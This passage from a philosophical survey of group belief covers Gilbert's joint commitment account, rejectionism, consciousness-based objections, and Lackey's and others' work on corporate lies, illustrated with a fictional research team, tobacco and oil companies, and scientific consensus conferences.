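Gilbert had also argued in 2002 that something else deserves the name "collective acceptance" more than group views do. This is a serious difficulty for rejectionists, as an example shows. Suppose Ada's team has answered that current methods will carry over, but then agrees to assume for a safety plan that they won't. The members now jointly stand behind both a view and an assumption that contradicts it. They would be puzzled by a charge of inconsistency, since they still think the methods will carry over and are assuming otherwise only for the plan.

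If the view and the assumption are both acceptances, rejectionists need another way to tell them apart. They could say that the team relies on its view in everything it does as a team, and on the assumption only in the safety plan. But reliance across contexts is one of the features rejectionists use to distinguish belief from acceptance. The example suggests that calling every group view an acceptance hides a difference that members recognize, though it does not prove that groups have beliefs.

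In 2003, Wray answered that rejectionism was still viable. He thought Gilbert's strongest criticism had shown that their real disagreement was about which background assumptions an account of collective belief may make. In Townsend's more detailed description, Gilbert assumes that Roz can truly and appropriately say, "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable," and tries to explain why. Gilbert's critics think a theory of belief should decide whether the sentence is true. Neither starting point is obviously wrong. Competent speakers are good evidence about what their words mean, but they also say things that aren't literally true, such as that the sun rises.

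De Ridder is less sympathetic to the appeal to method. He considers the suggestion, found in Tollefsen and in Gilbert and Pilchman, that belief might be involuntary only in human individuals, and that aliens, God or groups might be able to believe at will. He replies that nobody has evidence about what aliens can do, and that exempting groups looks ad hoc. He thinks anyone who proposes the exemption should at least sketch an account of belief that explains why groups can believe at will but individuals cannot.

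Such a sketch may be hard to supply. The natural explanation of why people cannot believe at will is that they cannot choose how things seem to them. Unless things can seem some way to a group, this explanation suggests that groups lack what makes an attitude a belief.

De Ridder's charge is fair against anyone who says that groups believe in the same sense as people do. It has less force against Gilbert and Pilchman, who are willing to give up that claim, but giving it up leaves rather little to argue about. They say themselves that the two sides disagree about categorization and that neither doubts that group views exist. A rejectionist who says that a company has no beliefs, and an opponent who says that it has collective beliefs but not the kind individuals have, may expect exactly the same things of the company. If so, they disagree only about whether to use the word "belief". Their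 disagreement is about more than the word if one expects the company to abandon its view when the evidence changes and the other expects it to do so when its interests change.

### The argument from consciousness

Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue against group belief without appealing to acceptance at all. Their argument resembles Cohen's but does not define belief by a feeling:

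1. To believe that p is to take p to be true.
2. Anyone who takes p to be true is disposed to judge consciously that p when awake, clear-headed and considering the question.
3. Groups have no consciousness of their own.
4. Therefore, groups cannot believe that p.

Overgaard and Salice focus mostly on the connection between taking something to be true and being disposed to judge it so. They ask what else taking something to be true could consist in. A mathematician who assumes a proposition in order to refute it represents the world as being a certain way and is ready to draw conclusions from the proposition, so neither of these is enough.

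Behavior also doesn't settle whether someone believes a claim or only accepts it. Overgaard and Salice borrow an example from the philosopher William Alston, in which a military commander has no reliable information about where the enemy is. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense on that assumption. A commander who believed the enemy was on the hill might give the same orders, though this one has no settled opinion about it. Overgaard and Salice also find it barely coherent that someone could take a claim to be true if it would never seem true to her, however carefully she considered it. They compare her to someone who supposedly likes chili but is not disposed to enjoy eating it.

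Gilbert and Pilchman would reply that these are facts about individuals. Overgaard and Salice respond with a dilemma. Native speakers of English can tell at once that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical, even if they don't know the rule. Psychologists may explain this by a state in the speaker that represents the rule and influences her judgments, but she does not believe the rule, since she has no answer when asked about it. If a state with the right content and the right influence on behavior is enough for a group to believe something, it should be enough for a person too, and the speaker would believe the rule after all. If it is not enough for a person, defenders of group belief must explain why it is enough for a group. They cannot merely repeat that groups are different, especially if they argue from the similarities between groups and people.

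In a divergence case, such as the hiring committee, the members cannot do the conscious judging on the group's behalf, because no member is disposed to judge that the group's view is true. Overgaard and Salice also insist that whoever has the belief must have the disposition to judge it true. If a man were partly made up of tiny conscious people, and some of them judged that p, it would not follow that he believed that p.

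A more promising reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the way a pain hurts. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and guiding action. Christian List, who thinks organized groups can have beliefs, holds that they certainly have access consciousness. A finding that a company circulates to all its departments does seem to be available in this way. If belief requires only access consciousness, groups may have beliefs.

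Overgaard and Salice doubt this for two reasons. First, Block himself denies that a creature with no experience could have access consciousness. Second, information can be available to someone who is not thinking about it. Jack's belief that penguins live at the South Pole is available to him while he looks in the fridge for beer, but he is not then judging anything about penguins. They admit that the first point rests on intuition, and they leave defenders of group belief to find a better account of conscious judgment.

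This is probably the strongest argument that groups do not believe things in the way people do, and Gilbert's distinction between members' motives and group reasons does not answer it. But it applies to every group, however honestly the group gathers evidence, so it cannot distinguish a company's considered judgment from a convenient one. It also does not show that groups accept things. Overgaard and Salice do not discuss acceptance, and they leave open that groups may have states that work much as beliefs do, or may even be conscious. They add that people who want to explain and predict group behavior may not need to care whether these states are beliefs in the full sense.

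A commander who only accepts that the enemy holds the hill would give the same orders as one who believes it, but he would probably answer differently if an old friend asked him after the battle what he had thought. So there is still a difference to look for. A group has no private thoughts apart from its members', so the best evidence of whether it believes something or only accepts it may be how its behavior differs between settings.

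### Committing to an answer

Townsend accepts that the rejectionists have found a real fault in Gilbert's account and tries to repair it. On Gilbert's formula, people commit themselves to believing that p as a body. Townsend points out that a person can commit himself to having a belief without having it. Someone might recognize that it would do him good to believe that his work is going well, and set out to acquire that belief, before he has decided whether his work is going well. A group that jointly commits itself to believing p may be in the same position. It can have excellent reasons for the commitment, such as profit, that are no reason to think that p is true.

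Townsend borrows his remedy from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. She observes that some attitudes consist in having settled a question. Someone who settles whether p is true thereby comes to believe p, and anyone may then ask her for reasons that bear on whether it is true. Supposing something for the sake of argument, by contrast, resembles an action performed for a purpose. Townsend puts acceptance in the same class. On his revised formula, a group believes p if and only if its members are "jointly committed to p as true".

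Townsend's account keeps the most useful part of Gilbert's. Members still owe it to one another to speak and act in keeping with their commitment, and they must also answer challenges to p with the right kind of reasons. Townsend concedes that if emulating a single believer already includes being committed to p as true, he is interpreting Gilbert more than revising her. But he doesn't count all of her examples as group beliefs. He thinks the alliance formed a belief, because the delegates discussed whether bombing would work, but he suspects that Roz and Mark did not, because they do not seem to have settled anything about defensive wars.

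These two cases differ less than they seem to. The delegates had all decided to stop the bombing before anyone spoke, and neither they nor Roz cared much whether what they said was true. In the alliance, though, a delegate offered a reason bearing on the question and the others adopted it, whereas Mark spoke forcefully and Roz gave in. If that difference is enough for belief, a group can come to believe something through a discussion that none of its members takes very seriously.

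The revised formula is also vulnerable to the argument from consciousness, since Townsend does not claim that a group is disposed to judge anything consciously. But it makes the dispute over voluntariness easier to handle, because people can decide to say that p in order to protect their budget, but they cannot use that reason to settle whether p is true.

Whether the seven researchers believe that the methods will carry over, or only accept it, depends largely on what they would count as an objection. Suppose Grace comes to the next meeting with a test in which the current methods failed on a larger model. If her colleagues feel they must explain the result or change their answer, they have treated that answer as one about whether the methods will carry over. If they tell her the result is irrelevant because the budget is not yet safe, they have only accepted that the methods will carry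 over.

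## Telling a group's belief from its lies and convenient stances

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, raised an objection to Gilbert's account in 2020. If a group can come to believe something by agreeing on it, a company's directors may be able to make a false statement sincere by agreeing on it before publication. This resembles the rejectionists' complaint that groups can adopt views at will, but Lackey thinks that groups do have beliefs and wants an account on which they can also lie.

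### The tobacco company and the oil company

Lackey relies on two cases, which de Ridder quotes in full. In the first, the directors of Philip Morris know of massive scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer and heart disease, and they all believe it. Because so much money is at stake, they agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for health, and the company prints this in its advertising. Lackey describes the case on Oxford University Press's blog as a slightly fictionalized version of a real one.

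In the second case, BP is spraying dispersants after the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and environmental groups complain that they are toxic. As Lackey tells it, BP's executives agree that the dispersants are safe and announce this through the media. They do so to protect the company's finances and reputation, without caring whether it is true.

On Lackey's definition, a speaker lies to an audience if and only if three conditions hold:

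1. The speaker states that p to the audience.
2. The speaker believes that p is false.
3. The speaker intends, in stating that p, to deceive the audience about whether p.

On Gilbert's account, the directors' agreement gives the tobacco company the belief that smoking is harmless. The company has then said what it believes, so the second condition isn't met, even though the company certainly seems to lie. The oil executives have no opinion about the dispersants, so their statement is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. But they also meet Gilbert's conditions, so on her account BP believes that the dispersants are safe.

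Gilbert's distinction between the members' motives and the group's reasons doesn't help here, because the directors openly agree on their position for the sake of money, just as Ada's colleagues would if she proposed answering yes to protect the budget.

A defender of Gilbert could say that the tobacco directors made two joint commitments, one to believe that smoking is harmful and another to tell the public that it isn't. The company would then believe that smoking is harmful, and its advertising would be a lie. Lackey answers that the directors need not make the first commitment. Each director believes that smoking is harmful, but Gilbert herself insists that shared opinions are not enough to make a group view. In the BP case, the oil executives have no earlier view that could count as the company's real belief.

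The two-commitment reply probably fits many real boards. Directors who have discussed a report on lung cancer and planned a response to it have usually settled among themselves that the report is right. But directors could easily avoid forming a group belief by reading the report separately and never mentioning it at a meeting. According to the reply, the company would then have no belief that smoking is harmful, and its advertisements would be sincere.

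### Blame without lying

In *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, Schwengerer (2022) accepts that the tobacco company is not lying. He thinks it still seems to have done something wrong because it deliberately formed its belief badly.

He borrows from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg the idea that people are entitled to expect one another, as believers, to use reliable methods and to keep their beliefs in line with their evidence. They are also entitled to expect people in certain positions to have certain evidence. If a physicist skips every talk and article that might contradict his pet theory, his belief may fit the evidence he has, but he lacks evidence that he ought to have.

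On Schwengerer's view, what the company did wrong depends on whether the scientific evidence belongs to the company or only to its directors. If it belongs to the company, the company believes something that its own evidence contradicts. The evidence might belong only to the directors if they have also jointly accepted that there are no relevant studies, or that the studies are unreliable. In that case, the company's belief fits its evidence, but the company is at fault in the same way as the physicist. A tobacco company ought to know whether its products are safe, and these studies were easily available to it because its directors had read them.

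Pettigrew (2022) makes a similar point about liability in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*. Suppose you are about to pour a guest a drink from a bottle in the fridge when your housemate messages to warn you that one of the bottles contains white spirit, a paint thinner. The preview on your phone cuts off before it says which bottle, and you pour the drink without opening the message. The guest becomes seriously ill. You are liable even though you didn't know the drink was harmful, because you avoided finding out. Pettigrew thinks Philip Morris could, in some sense, write its internal rules so that it believed whatever suited it. It would still be liable, because a company that sells cigarettes needs procedures for finding out whether they are safe.

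Schwengerer and Pettigrew are right that a company can be at fault without lying. But every director knows that smoking is dangerous and wants customers to think otherwise, whereas in the bottle example you don't know which bottle is dangerous. A smoker who read the board minutes years later would complain that the company had deceived him, and it would be odd to reply that it had only reasoned badly.

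### De Ridder's two conditions

Lackey argued that the joint commitment account cannot be repaired by saying that joint commitments produce beliefs only if they are suitably connected to truth, for two reasons. The first is that the standard examples of group belief lack this connection. A hiring committee that settles on everyone's second choice mostly wants to avoid a quarrel. The American Academy of Pediatrics might, out of concern for public health, commit itself to the view that vaccines do not cause autism, even if its members still disagreed about the evidence.

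Her second reason is that people form many beliefs in ways that are not sensitive to truth. Examples are wishful thinking and group polarization, in which discussion drives people toward more extreme opinions. A condition that excluded such beliefs would be too strict.

De Ridder replies that even a person's beliefs do not have to be sensitive to truth or evidence. To believe something, a person only has to regard it as true. He therefore asks what it would mean for a claim to seem true to a group, and considers two conditions that could be added to Gilbert's.

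- **The first condition:** a group believes that p only if all its operative members individually believe that p.
- **The second condition:** a group believes that p only if its operative members individually believe that the procedure by which they form the joint commitment is reliable, meaning that it is likely to lead to true results.

The first condition deals with both of Lackey's cases, because the tobacco directors disbelieve the official position and the oil executives have no opinion. But de Ridder drops this condition because it would prevent a group from believing anything that its operative members don't already believe. Gilbert's account allows such beliefs, which was one of its main attractions.

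The second condition requires the members to trust how they reached the view, but they do not each have to hold it. De Ridder imagines a philosophy department that wants to know whether joining a larger school of humanities would help it survive budget cuts. The members share what they know, correct misunderstandings, and score the pros and cons in a table. They then accept whichever option comes out as more plausible. Each member thinks that their perspective is limited and that this is a good way to pool what they all know, so the department believes the result.

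De Ridder adds that what counts as the procedure depends on who is deciding, by what method and on what topic, so people may trust their committee's votes on one subject and not on another. De Ridder does not require them to have thought about reliability, as long as they would call the procedure reliable if asked and have no reason to think otherwise. The procedure may be new, but they must think it likely to give the right answer this time. They must also trust what goes into it. For example, someone who generally trusts majority voting should not trust a vote held after a dinner with plenty of wine.

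On this account, Philip Morris does not believe that smoking is harmless, because the directors know they did not choose their position in a way likely to lead to the truth. The same goes for BP and the dispersants. The hiring committee and the pediatricians may or may not have beliefs, depending on what they think of their own procedures. The committee has a belief if its members voted because they thought voting would identify the best candidate, but not if they voted only because the rules required it or to keep the peace. Groups prone to wishful thinking or polarization can still have beliefs, because their members may wrongly trust a bad procedure.

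De Ridder says that his account distinguishes group beliefs from group lies. It shows that Philip Morris does not believe its advertising, but Lackey's definition of lying also requires the company to believe that the advertising is false. If the directors never jointly committed themselves to the view that smoking is harmful, the company has no such belief on de Ridder's account. To call the advertising a lie, he would then need either the two-commitment reply or a weaker definition of lying, on which saying something one does not believe is enough.

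### A board that defers to an expert

An anonymous referee suggested a harder case to de Ridder. The directors of a tobacco company have excellent evidence that smoking increases the risk of heart disease, and they want to hide it. They find a respected academic who has cast doubt on the link and decide that the company will defer to him. They consider this a reliable procedure because his work is generally reliable. The company would then believe that the link is doubtful, even though the directors set out to deceive people.

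De Ridder answers that it depends on what the directors think of the academic's opinion on this question. If they still find their own evidence compelling, they think he is wrong about heart disease. They therefore do not trust the procedure on this occasion, and the company does not believe that the link is doubtful. If they instead think that he knows about their evidence and has better evidence against it, the company really does believe that the link is doubtful, and most of the directors have probably changed their own minds.

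Honest directors could not end up in the second situation as easily as de Ridder suggests. They chose this academic because of what he would say, and would have looked for somebody else if he had found the link convincing. Such a search leads to doubt that smoking causes heart disease whether or not it does, so directors who remember how they searched have a good reason to distrust the result. To meet the second condition, they would have to deceive themselves about the search.

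### What the second condition costs

A critic might say that the second condition brings back the first. A member who trusts the procedure should normally believe its results, just as a layperson should normally believe an expert. De Ridder admits the condition puts rational pressure on dissenters, but he thinks they can sometimes resist it. A dissenter may think a good procedure went wrong this once by bad luck, perhaps because the others missed her point. Or she may simply be unable to believe the result. She cannot think the procedure has a systematic fault, because then she would no longer trust it.

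Even if all the members end up agreeing, de Ridder's explanation differs from that of a summativist, who says that the group believes something because its members do. On de Ridder's account, the members may come to believe it because the group does.

De Ridder also uses the second condition to answer Hakli's objection that groups can believe at will. The members can choose a procedure, but they cannot choose to believe that it is reliable. If they trust majority voting and already know how everyone will vote, they can choose the group's belief by choosing to vote. De Ridder compares them to someone whose friends all came to think that eating animals was wrong after reading a certain book. If that person is sure that the book would convince him too, he can acquire the belief by reading it. In both cases the control is only indirect. Bribing the voters would not let the group believe what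 it likes, because members who knew about the bribes would stop trusting the vote.

Groups still have a freedom that people lack, which is to look at the evidence and then decline to form any view. De Ridder does not think this matters, because if people someday learned to stop a belief from forming, the beliefs they allowed to form would still be beliefs.

This answers Hakli better than Gilbert's reply about Fran and Trudy, because the couple cannot simply decide to regard telling each other that their future is bright as a good way to find out whether it is. It does not answer the argument from consciousness, because the members, not the group, trust the procedure.

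De Ridder admits that group beliefs become rarer on his account. It is easy to think of more cases like Lackey's, and he thinks people often speak loosely when they call the resulting positions beliefs. Cases where a group's belief diverges from its members' beliefs become rarer too, since members who trust a procedure will usually come to agree with its result. Many of Gilbert's small conversational examples would presumably fail the test. For example, Joe and Karen agreed that it was a lovely day only to be pleasant, and neither would call that a reliable way to judge the weather.

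### Lackey's own account

Lackey proposes a different account in her 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*. A group believes that p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe that p and the bases of their beliefs, taken together, are not "substantively incoherent". The basis of a belief is the evidence or reasons on which the person holds it.

On this account, the tobacco company believes that smoking is harmful because its directors all believe it on the same evidence, so its advertising is a lie. No agreement among the directors can change this, because what they agree to doesn't affect what the company believes. The oil company has no belief about its dispersants because its executives have none.

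The requirement about bases is more controversial. Jeff Dunn's review of *The Epistemology of Groups* illustrates it with a department whose members all think that one candidate would be the best hire. Half of them want the department to thrive and consider her the best teacher and researcher. The other half want to destroy the department and consider her the worst. Lackey would deny that the department believes the candidate is the best hire, because she thinks a group belief should be open to evaluation against evidence and useful in deciding what to do next. If the department learned that the candidate was an excellent researcher, it would be unclear whether this supported the shared opinion or undermined it.

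Dunn objects that the same difficulty arises when people's reasons are compatible. Suppose a group of national security advisers all think a foreign country is stable. Some rely mainly on its economy and others mainly on its politics, and both look good. If the economy gets worse, it is unclear whether the group's belief is still well supported, and the advisers would also want different contingency plans. If such difficulties prevent group belief, groups will have beliefs only when their members agree for nearly the same reasons.

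Pettigrew offers a counterexample from science. Half the researchers in a field prefer a theory because they consider it simpler than its competitor and care most about simplicity. The other half think it is less simple but explains more, and they care most about explanation. Their reasons contradict one another, but Pettigrew thinks the scientific community believes the theory. This belief would explain why the community funds research that makes sense only if the theory is true, and why its textbooks give the theory most of the space.

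Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, argues that Lackey's account also gives companies a way to avoid lying. She imagines a journalist who asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its extended-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the coating. The spokesperson has the authority to answer but doesn't know what the company believes, so she makes her best guess and says it is safe. Nearly all the board members know from confidential tests that it isn't. On Lackey's view, the company has asserted something it believes is false. But a lie also requires an intention to deceive, and the board members didn't know she was going to speak. On accounts that require the members to have that intention, the company did not lie, even if an executive had deliberately kept the spokesperson ignorant for this purpose.

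Hyska also notes that a company could be wrong about its own beliefs. Suppose each board member has seen the tests but thinks that the others haven't. On Lackey's account, the company believes that the crushed drug is unsafe, although every board member would report that it believes the opposite. The board could therefore honestly approve an official position as the company's view even though it contradicts what the company believes.

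### Responding to evidence

Lackey thought her objection about lies counted against all non-summative accounts, but Dunn shows that it applies only to those that let members choose the group's belief. He describes three workers who must decide whether to take a pay cut to fund new safety measures. They agree that the cut is worthwhile only if there is serious danger, the measures will work and the cost is bearable. If each worker rejects a different one of these claims, nobody favors the pay cut, but a majority accepts each claim. If the group's charter requires them to vote on the claims and accept what follows, the group believes that the pay cut is worthwhile, even though no worker believes this or could have made the group believe it by deciding to.

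Brown (2023), in *Group belief and direction of fit*, uses one of Lackey's arguments against her. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. A belief should fit the world, so evidence that it is false is a reason to give it up. With a desire, the aim is to change the world to fit it, so someone who wants a cup of coffee has no reason to stop wanting it just because she hasn't got one. Lackey had argued that Philip Morris's official position depends on how the company wants the world to be, and so resembles a desire more than a belief.

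Brown replies that summative accounts, including Lackey's, do not make group beliefs respond to the group's evidence either. She imagines ten detectives who all know that a local criminal called Bill has confessed to a murder and that his fingerprints were on the victim's wallet. Five other facts, about the time of the murder, Bill's movements and the trains, are meant to add up to an alibi. Each is known to eight of the detectives, but no detective knows all five, so each reasonably believes that Bill is guilty. On a summative account, the team believes this too, even though the five facts together rule Bill out and most of its members know each one.

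Lackey's requirement that the bases be coherent does not solve the problem. In an example Brown takes from Lackey's book, a hundred museum guards all think a thief was a man. Twenty think so because the thief had a goatee, another twenty because he had a baritone voice, and so on. These reasons fit together. But each set of twenty also has evidence against another set's reason, such as evidence that the goatee was fake. If the guards shared everything they knew, they would no longer have good reason to think the thief was a man. On Lackey's account, the guards still believe it as a group.

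A summativist could say that people, too, believe things their evidence does not support. Lackey herself denies that the guards' belief is justified. Brown replies that people usually go wrong because they have limited time or ability, whereas summative groups can go wrong with even the simplest evidence. Suppose the members of a department all expect Dr. X to be its next chair, and then the head of the university tells Dr. X that this will not happen. If Dr. X keeps the news to herself, her colleagues go on expecting her to be chair, and so does the department on a summative account, even though nobody lacks the time or intelligence to understand the news.

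Brown thinks two other accounts do better. A functionalist about belief holds that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. The belief that it is raining, for example, tends to come from evidence of rain and to make people bring in the washing if they want it dry. A company believes something if it has a state with causes and effects of this kind, whatever its directors think. An interpretationist says that a group has a belief if ascribing it lets us predict or explain the group's behavior better than we could otherwise, assuming the group acts fairly rationally. Since a rational agent responds to evidence, both accounts make responding to evidence part of belief. A group can do this by having one person or a computer work out what all the evidence supports.

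These accounts give a plausible result for the tobacco company. If Philip Morris hid unfavorable studies and set money aside for lawsuits from dying smokers, we could more easily predict what it did next by supposing that it believed smoking was harmful. We could not learn this from its advertising alone, because we would need to know how the company behaved when it was not addressing the public.

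Brown's argument also has a weakness. She says that anyone who holds a non-summative account of belief should also hold a non-summative account of evidence, so that what the members know does not automatically become the group's evidence. This allows for the tobacco company in Schwengerer's second reading, whose belief fits its evidence because its directors have kept the studies out of that evidence. Responding to evidence is a demanding test only if there is some limit on what a company may refuse to count as evidence.

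### Several meanings of "the group believes"

Pettigrew doubts that any of these accounts covers every case, because he thinks "the group believes" is ambiguous. Following the philosopher Christian List, he distinguishes an aggregate sense, which summarizes what members think, from a corporate sense, which concerns the group itself.

The aggregate sense leaves open whose opinions count. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is naturally read as a claim about most Russians, while a sentence about what Russia believed at the peace talks of 1917 is naturally read as a claim about a few diplomats. The aggregate sense also leaves open how many of these people must agree, which may depend on what the listener will use the information for. If 70 percent of the scientists on a climate panel think warming will stay below three degrees, you might tell a curious friend that the panel believes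 this, but hesitate to tell a minister about to set policy.

The corporate sense covers the functionalist and interpretationist accounts, but Pettigrew adds groups that have beliefs only because of their rules. A jury may believe that the defendant is innocent even though every juror has seen conclusive but inadmissible evidence against him and thinks he is guilty. The jury does too little for an interpretationist to find a pattern in its behavior. Pettigrew thinks its belief comes from the rules juries follow, and that Gilbert described one such set of rules and mistook it for the nature of group belief.

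Two sets of rules can even conflict. Pettigrew gives an example in which three members of a hiring committee rank four candidates:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Agnes | Bethany | Caleb | Dragan |
| Second | Agnes | Dragan | Caleb | Bethany |
| Third | Bethany | Dragan | Caleb | Agnes |

The committee members discuss the candidates and agree to present Caleb as the best, since he is the only one whom nobody ranked last. But suppose that the official rules forbid discussion and require the committee to add up each candidate's ranks and hire whoever has the lowest total. Agnes would then be hired, with a total of 6 to Caleb's 9. Pettigrew thinks that the committee believes in one sense that Caleb is best and in another that Agnes is.

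In a 2021 post of the same title, he agrees with Lackey that we need some sense of group belief that lets us identify lies, but he doubts that every legitimate sense must do so. This position is sensible, but someone who accuses a company of lying still has to say in which sense it believed the opposite, and why that sense is the relevant one.

Pettigrew worries mainly that ascribing beliefs to groups is ambiguous in a way that misleads people even when speakers are honest. If a newspaper reports that a country believes an invasion is just, but means only that its top officials do, readers may think badly of millions of citizens who don't believe it. He recommends that people stop ascribing beliefs to groups wherever misunderstanding is likely, and spell out what they mean instead.

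### The seven researchers again

The differences between these accounts are easier to see in a single example. Suppose again that Ada's team agrees to say that current alignment methods will carry over to the next generation of models. All seven researchers are operative members, and they undertake to speak and plan as a team that believes this. As before, only Ada and Ben are confident enough to believe it themselves. The team reaches its answer in one of three ways:

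- **Trust:** the researchers share their test results, score the considerations on each side, and adopt the answer with the higher score. All seven think that this procedure is likely to get the question right.
- **Plan:** the research plan needs an answer by Friday, and the evidence does not settle the matter. They choose yes because it is easier to plan around.
- **Funders:** Ada says that the funders want a yes, and the others agree for that reason.

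The table shows whether the team believes its answer at the moment of agreement, before anyone has revised her own opinion.

| Account | Trust | Plan | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most members believe it | No | No | No |
| Enough operative members believe it, on coherent bases (Lackey) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups only accept views (rejectionists) | No, only accepts it | No, only accepts it | No, only accepts it |
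| Joint commitment to the answer as true (Townsend) | Yes | No | No |
| Joint commitment, and every operative member believes the answer | No | No | No |
| Joint commitment, and every operative member trusts the procedure | Yes | No | No |
| Functionalist or interpretationist | Probably | Depends on later conduct | Probably not |
| "Believes" is ambiguous (Pettigrew) | In some senses | In some senses | In some senses |

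On the simple summative account, the team does not believe its answer in any of the three variants, because the same two of its seven members believe it each time, and two is not a majority. Lackey does not say what percentage is significant, but 29 percent seems low. If it were enough, and if Ada's and Ben's reasons were compatible, the team would believe its answer in all three variants on Lackey's account, even when it said yes to please the funders. De Ridder's first condition is not met in any variant, because five members do not believe the answer.

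Gilbert's verdicts do not vary either, because the researchers make the same commitment each time. Schwengerer could add that others are entitled to criticize how the team formed its belief in the second and third variants. Rejectionists say the team accepts the answer in all three, since it uses the answer as a premise in its work.

Townsend and de Ridder both count only the first variant as belief, for different reasons. For Townsend, it depends on which question the researchers have settled. In the first variant, they have settled whether the methods will carry over, and in the others only which answer would be useful. For de Ridder, it depends on whether they think their procedure is likely to lead to a true answer. Nobody supposes that an answer is likely to be true because it is the easiest to plan around or because the funders prefer it. Townsend and de Ridder could disagree about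 a team that discussed the evidence seriously but distrusted its own discussions, since it might settle the question in Townsend's sense without meeting de Ridder's condition.

The members' credences in the first variant will also probably change. If Grace trusts the procedure, its result gives her a reason to raise her credence from 0.3, and the others have the same reason to raise theirs. If most of them end up above 0.75, even a simple summativist would agree that the team believes its answer.

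A functionalist has to see what the team does next. In the first variant, the team would probably give up its answer if new tests contradicted it, since test results were part of the scoring. In the third, the answer would probably change when the funders changed their minds. The second is harder to classify, because the researchers might choose yes for convenience but then check it against every new result and be ready to drop it. A functionalist could say that they had come to believe it, although it began as a working assumption. De Ridder would ask whether they now trusted their way of maintaining the answer and had renewed their commitment to it on that basis.

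On Lackey's account, the team is not lying even in the third variant. Farid and Grace give the methods a 70 percent chance of failing, which is below the 75 percent that counts as belief in this example. No member believes that the methods will fail, so the team does not believe it either. When the team tells the funders yes, it is like the oil company, not the tobacco company. The same answer would have been a lie if most of the seven had been 90 percent sure, on coherent grounds, that the methods would fail, and had meant to deceive the funders.

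Pettigrew would say that "the team believes the methods will carry over" is false in all three variants if it summarizes the members' opinions, but true in all three if it reports the answer they adopted by their own informal rules. He would advise Ada to leave the sentence out of her report. In the first variant, she could write that seven researchers scored the evidence, that the result favored yes, and that only two had been confident of this beforehand. In the third, she would have to write that the team said yes because the funders wanted it to.

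## What scientific collaborations show

Research teams seem more likely to have beliefs than hiring committees or oil companies, because their job is to find out what is true. Staley (2004), in *The Evidence for the Top Quark*, suggests that a central aim of any scientific enterprise is to determine which general claims about the world can be supported by evidence. Wray's argument that groups adopt views as means to their goals is much weaker when applied to a team with this aim, because a view that contradicts the evidence is a poor means to finding the right answer.

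But scientists also want to win funding, get credit and publish before their rivals. Even a team that cared only about truth might help science more by publishing a bold conclusion for others to test than by waiting until its members were sure of it.

### Whether joint commitments slow science down

Gilbert argued in 2000 that scientific communities have beliefs of their own, and that these beliefs hold back change. If a scientist flatly denies a belief that her field is jointly committed to, she risks a rebuke or even ostracism. Gilbert believed the commitment could affect thought as well as speech, "inhibiting one from pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view" and inclining people to ignore contrary evidence. This would explain why outsiders contribute so much to scientific change. Someone from another field is party to few of the community's commitments, so she is free to contradict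 its beliefs.

The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen disputed this explanation by drawing on Donald MacKenzie's history of the proof of the four-color theorem, the result that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring countries differ. Her simpler explanation is that scientists learn during their training to see problems in certain ways, so people who trained elsewhere have an advantage when a problem needs to be seen differently. Outsiders would then succeed because of how they think, whether or not the insiders have promised one another anything.

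The two explanations may be hard to tell apart, though they seem to predict different things. If Gilbert is right, we might expect insiders to express doubts in private letters that they kept out of their papers. But Gilbert also thinks that a joint commitment can stop people from pursuing their doubts at all, in which case the letters wouldn't contain them either. Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, adds that a belief important enough for a whole field to commit to will already be in its textbooks and underlie much of its research. Scientists would resist evidence against such a belief even without a commitment, so any extra resistance caused by the commitment would be hard to detect.

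She also points out that if joint commitments are as common as Gilbert thinks, scientists have presumably also committed themselves to sharing counterevidence. A researcher who finds a result that contradicts her field's view must then break one of the two commitments. The shared belief slows science only if researchers usually uphold it instead of sharing the counterevidence, and Andersen sees no reason to assume that they do.

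Gilbert replied that if two people can form a collective belief by agreeing that it is a lovely day, scientists must form many as they talk about their work. Andersen accepts this for small groups. But she and Hanne Andersen have argued that such commitments dissolve rather easily, because members can sometimes break them without risking a rebuke when circumstances change. Agreement between two colleagues is also weak evidence of what a field of thousands believes.

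### Research teams and whole fields

In 2007, Wray argued that research teams can have collective knowledge but scientific fields cannot. He used the sociologist Émile Durkheim's distinction between two kinds of social cohesion. Members of a group with organic solidarity do different jobs and depend on one another, as the organs of a body do, and they organize themselves to advance a goal. Members of a group with mechanical solidarity are united only by similar thoughts and attitudes. Wray held that a group needs organic solidarity to have a view beyond its members' own opinions. A team whose statistician relies on its engineers has organic solidarity, but the specialists in a field mostly just have similar thoughts and attitudes.

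Rolin (2008), in *Science as collective knowledge*, replies that whole communities can also have collective knowledge, and have a reason to want it. Every scientist relies on background assumptions that she lacks the expertise to defend. If her community is jointly committed to them, the relevant experts are obligated to defend them against appropriate challenges, so she can responsibly use them in her own work. Andersen doubts that everyone in a field would take on such obligations for a mere assumption, or could work out which assumptions to choose. It also seems possible that experts owe their colleagues this help simply because they are experts.

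Andersen thinks that members of a scientific field rarely have a motive to form a joint commitment. By the time most specialists regard a claim as well established, nearly everyone in the field already believes it, and they gain little by also committing to it jointly. Her main exception is the consensus conference. These conferences are mostly confined to medicine, because doctors have to treat patients before researchers agree.

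The philosopher Paul Thagard attended one such conference, held by the U.S. National Institutes of Health in 1994, on ulcers and the theory that bacteria cause them. A panel of 14 people, chosen for their expertise and neutrality, heard 22 speakers and an open discussion, then deliberated in private and wrote a statement. They probably did not all agree with every part of it. Andersen finds it plausible that the whole research community let the statement stand as its view, with most members doing so tacitly. But the panel called its statement a "snapshot in time", which did little to discourage people from looking for contrary evidence.

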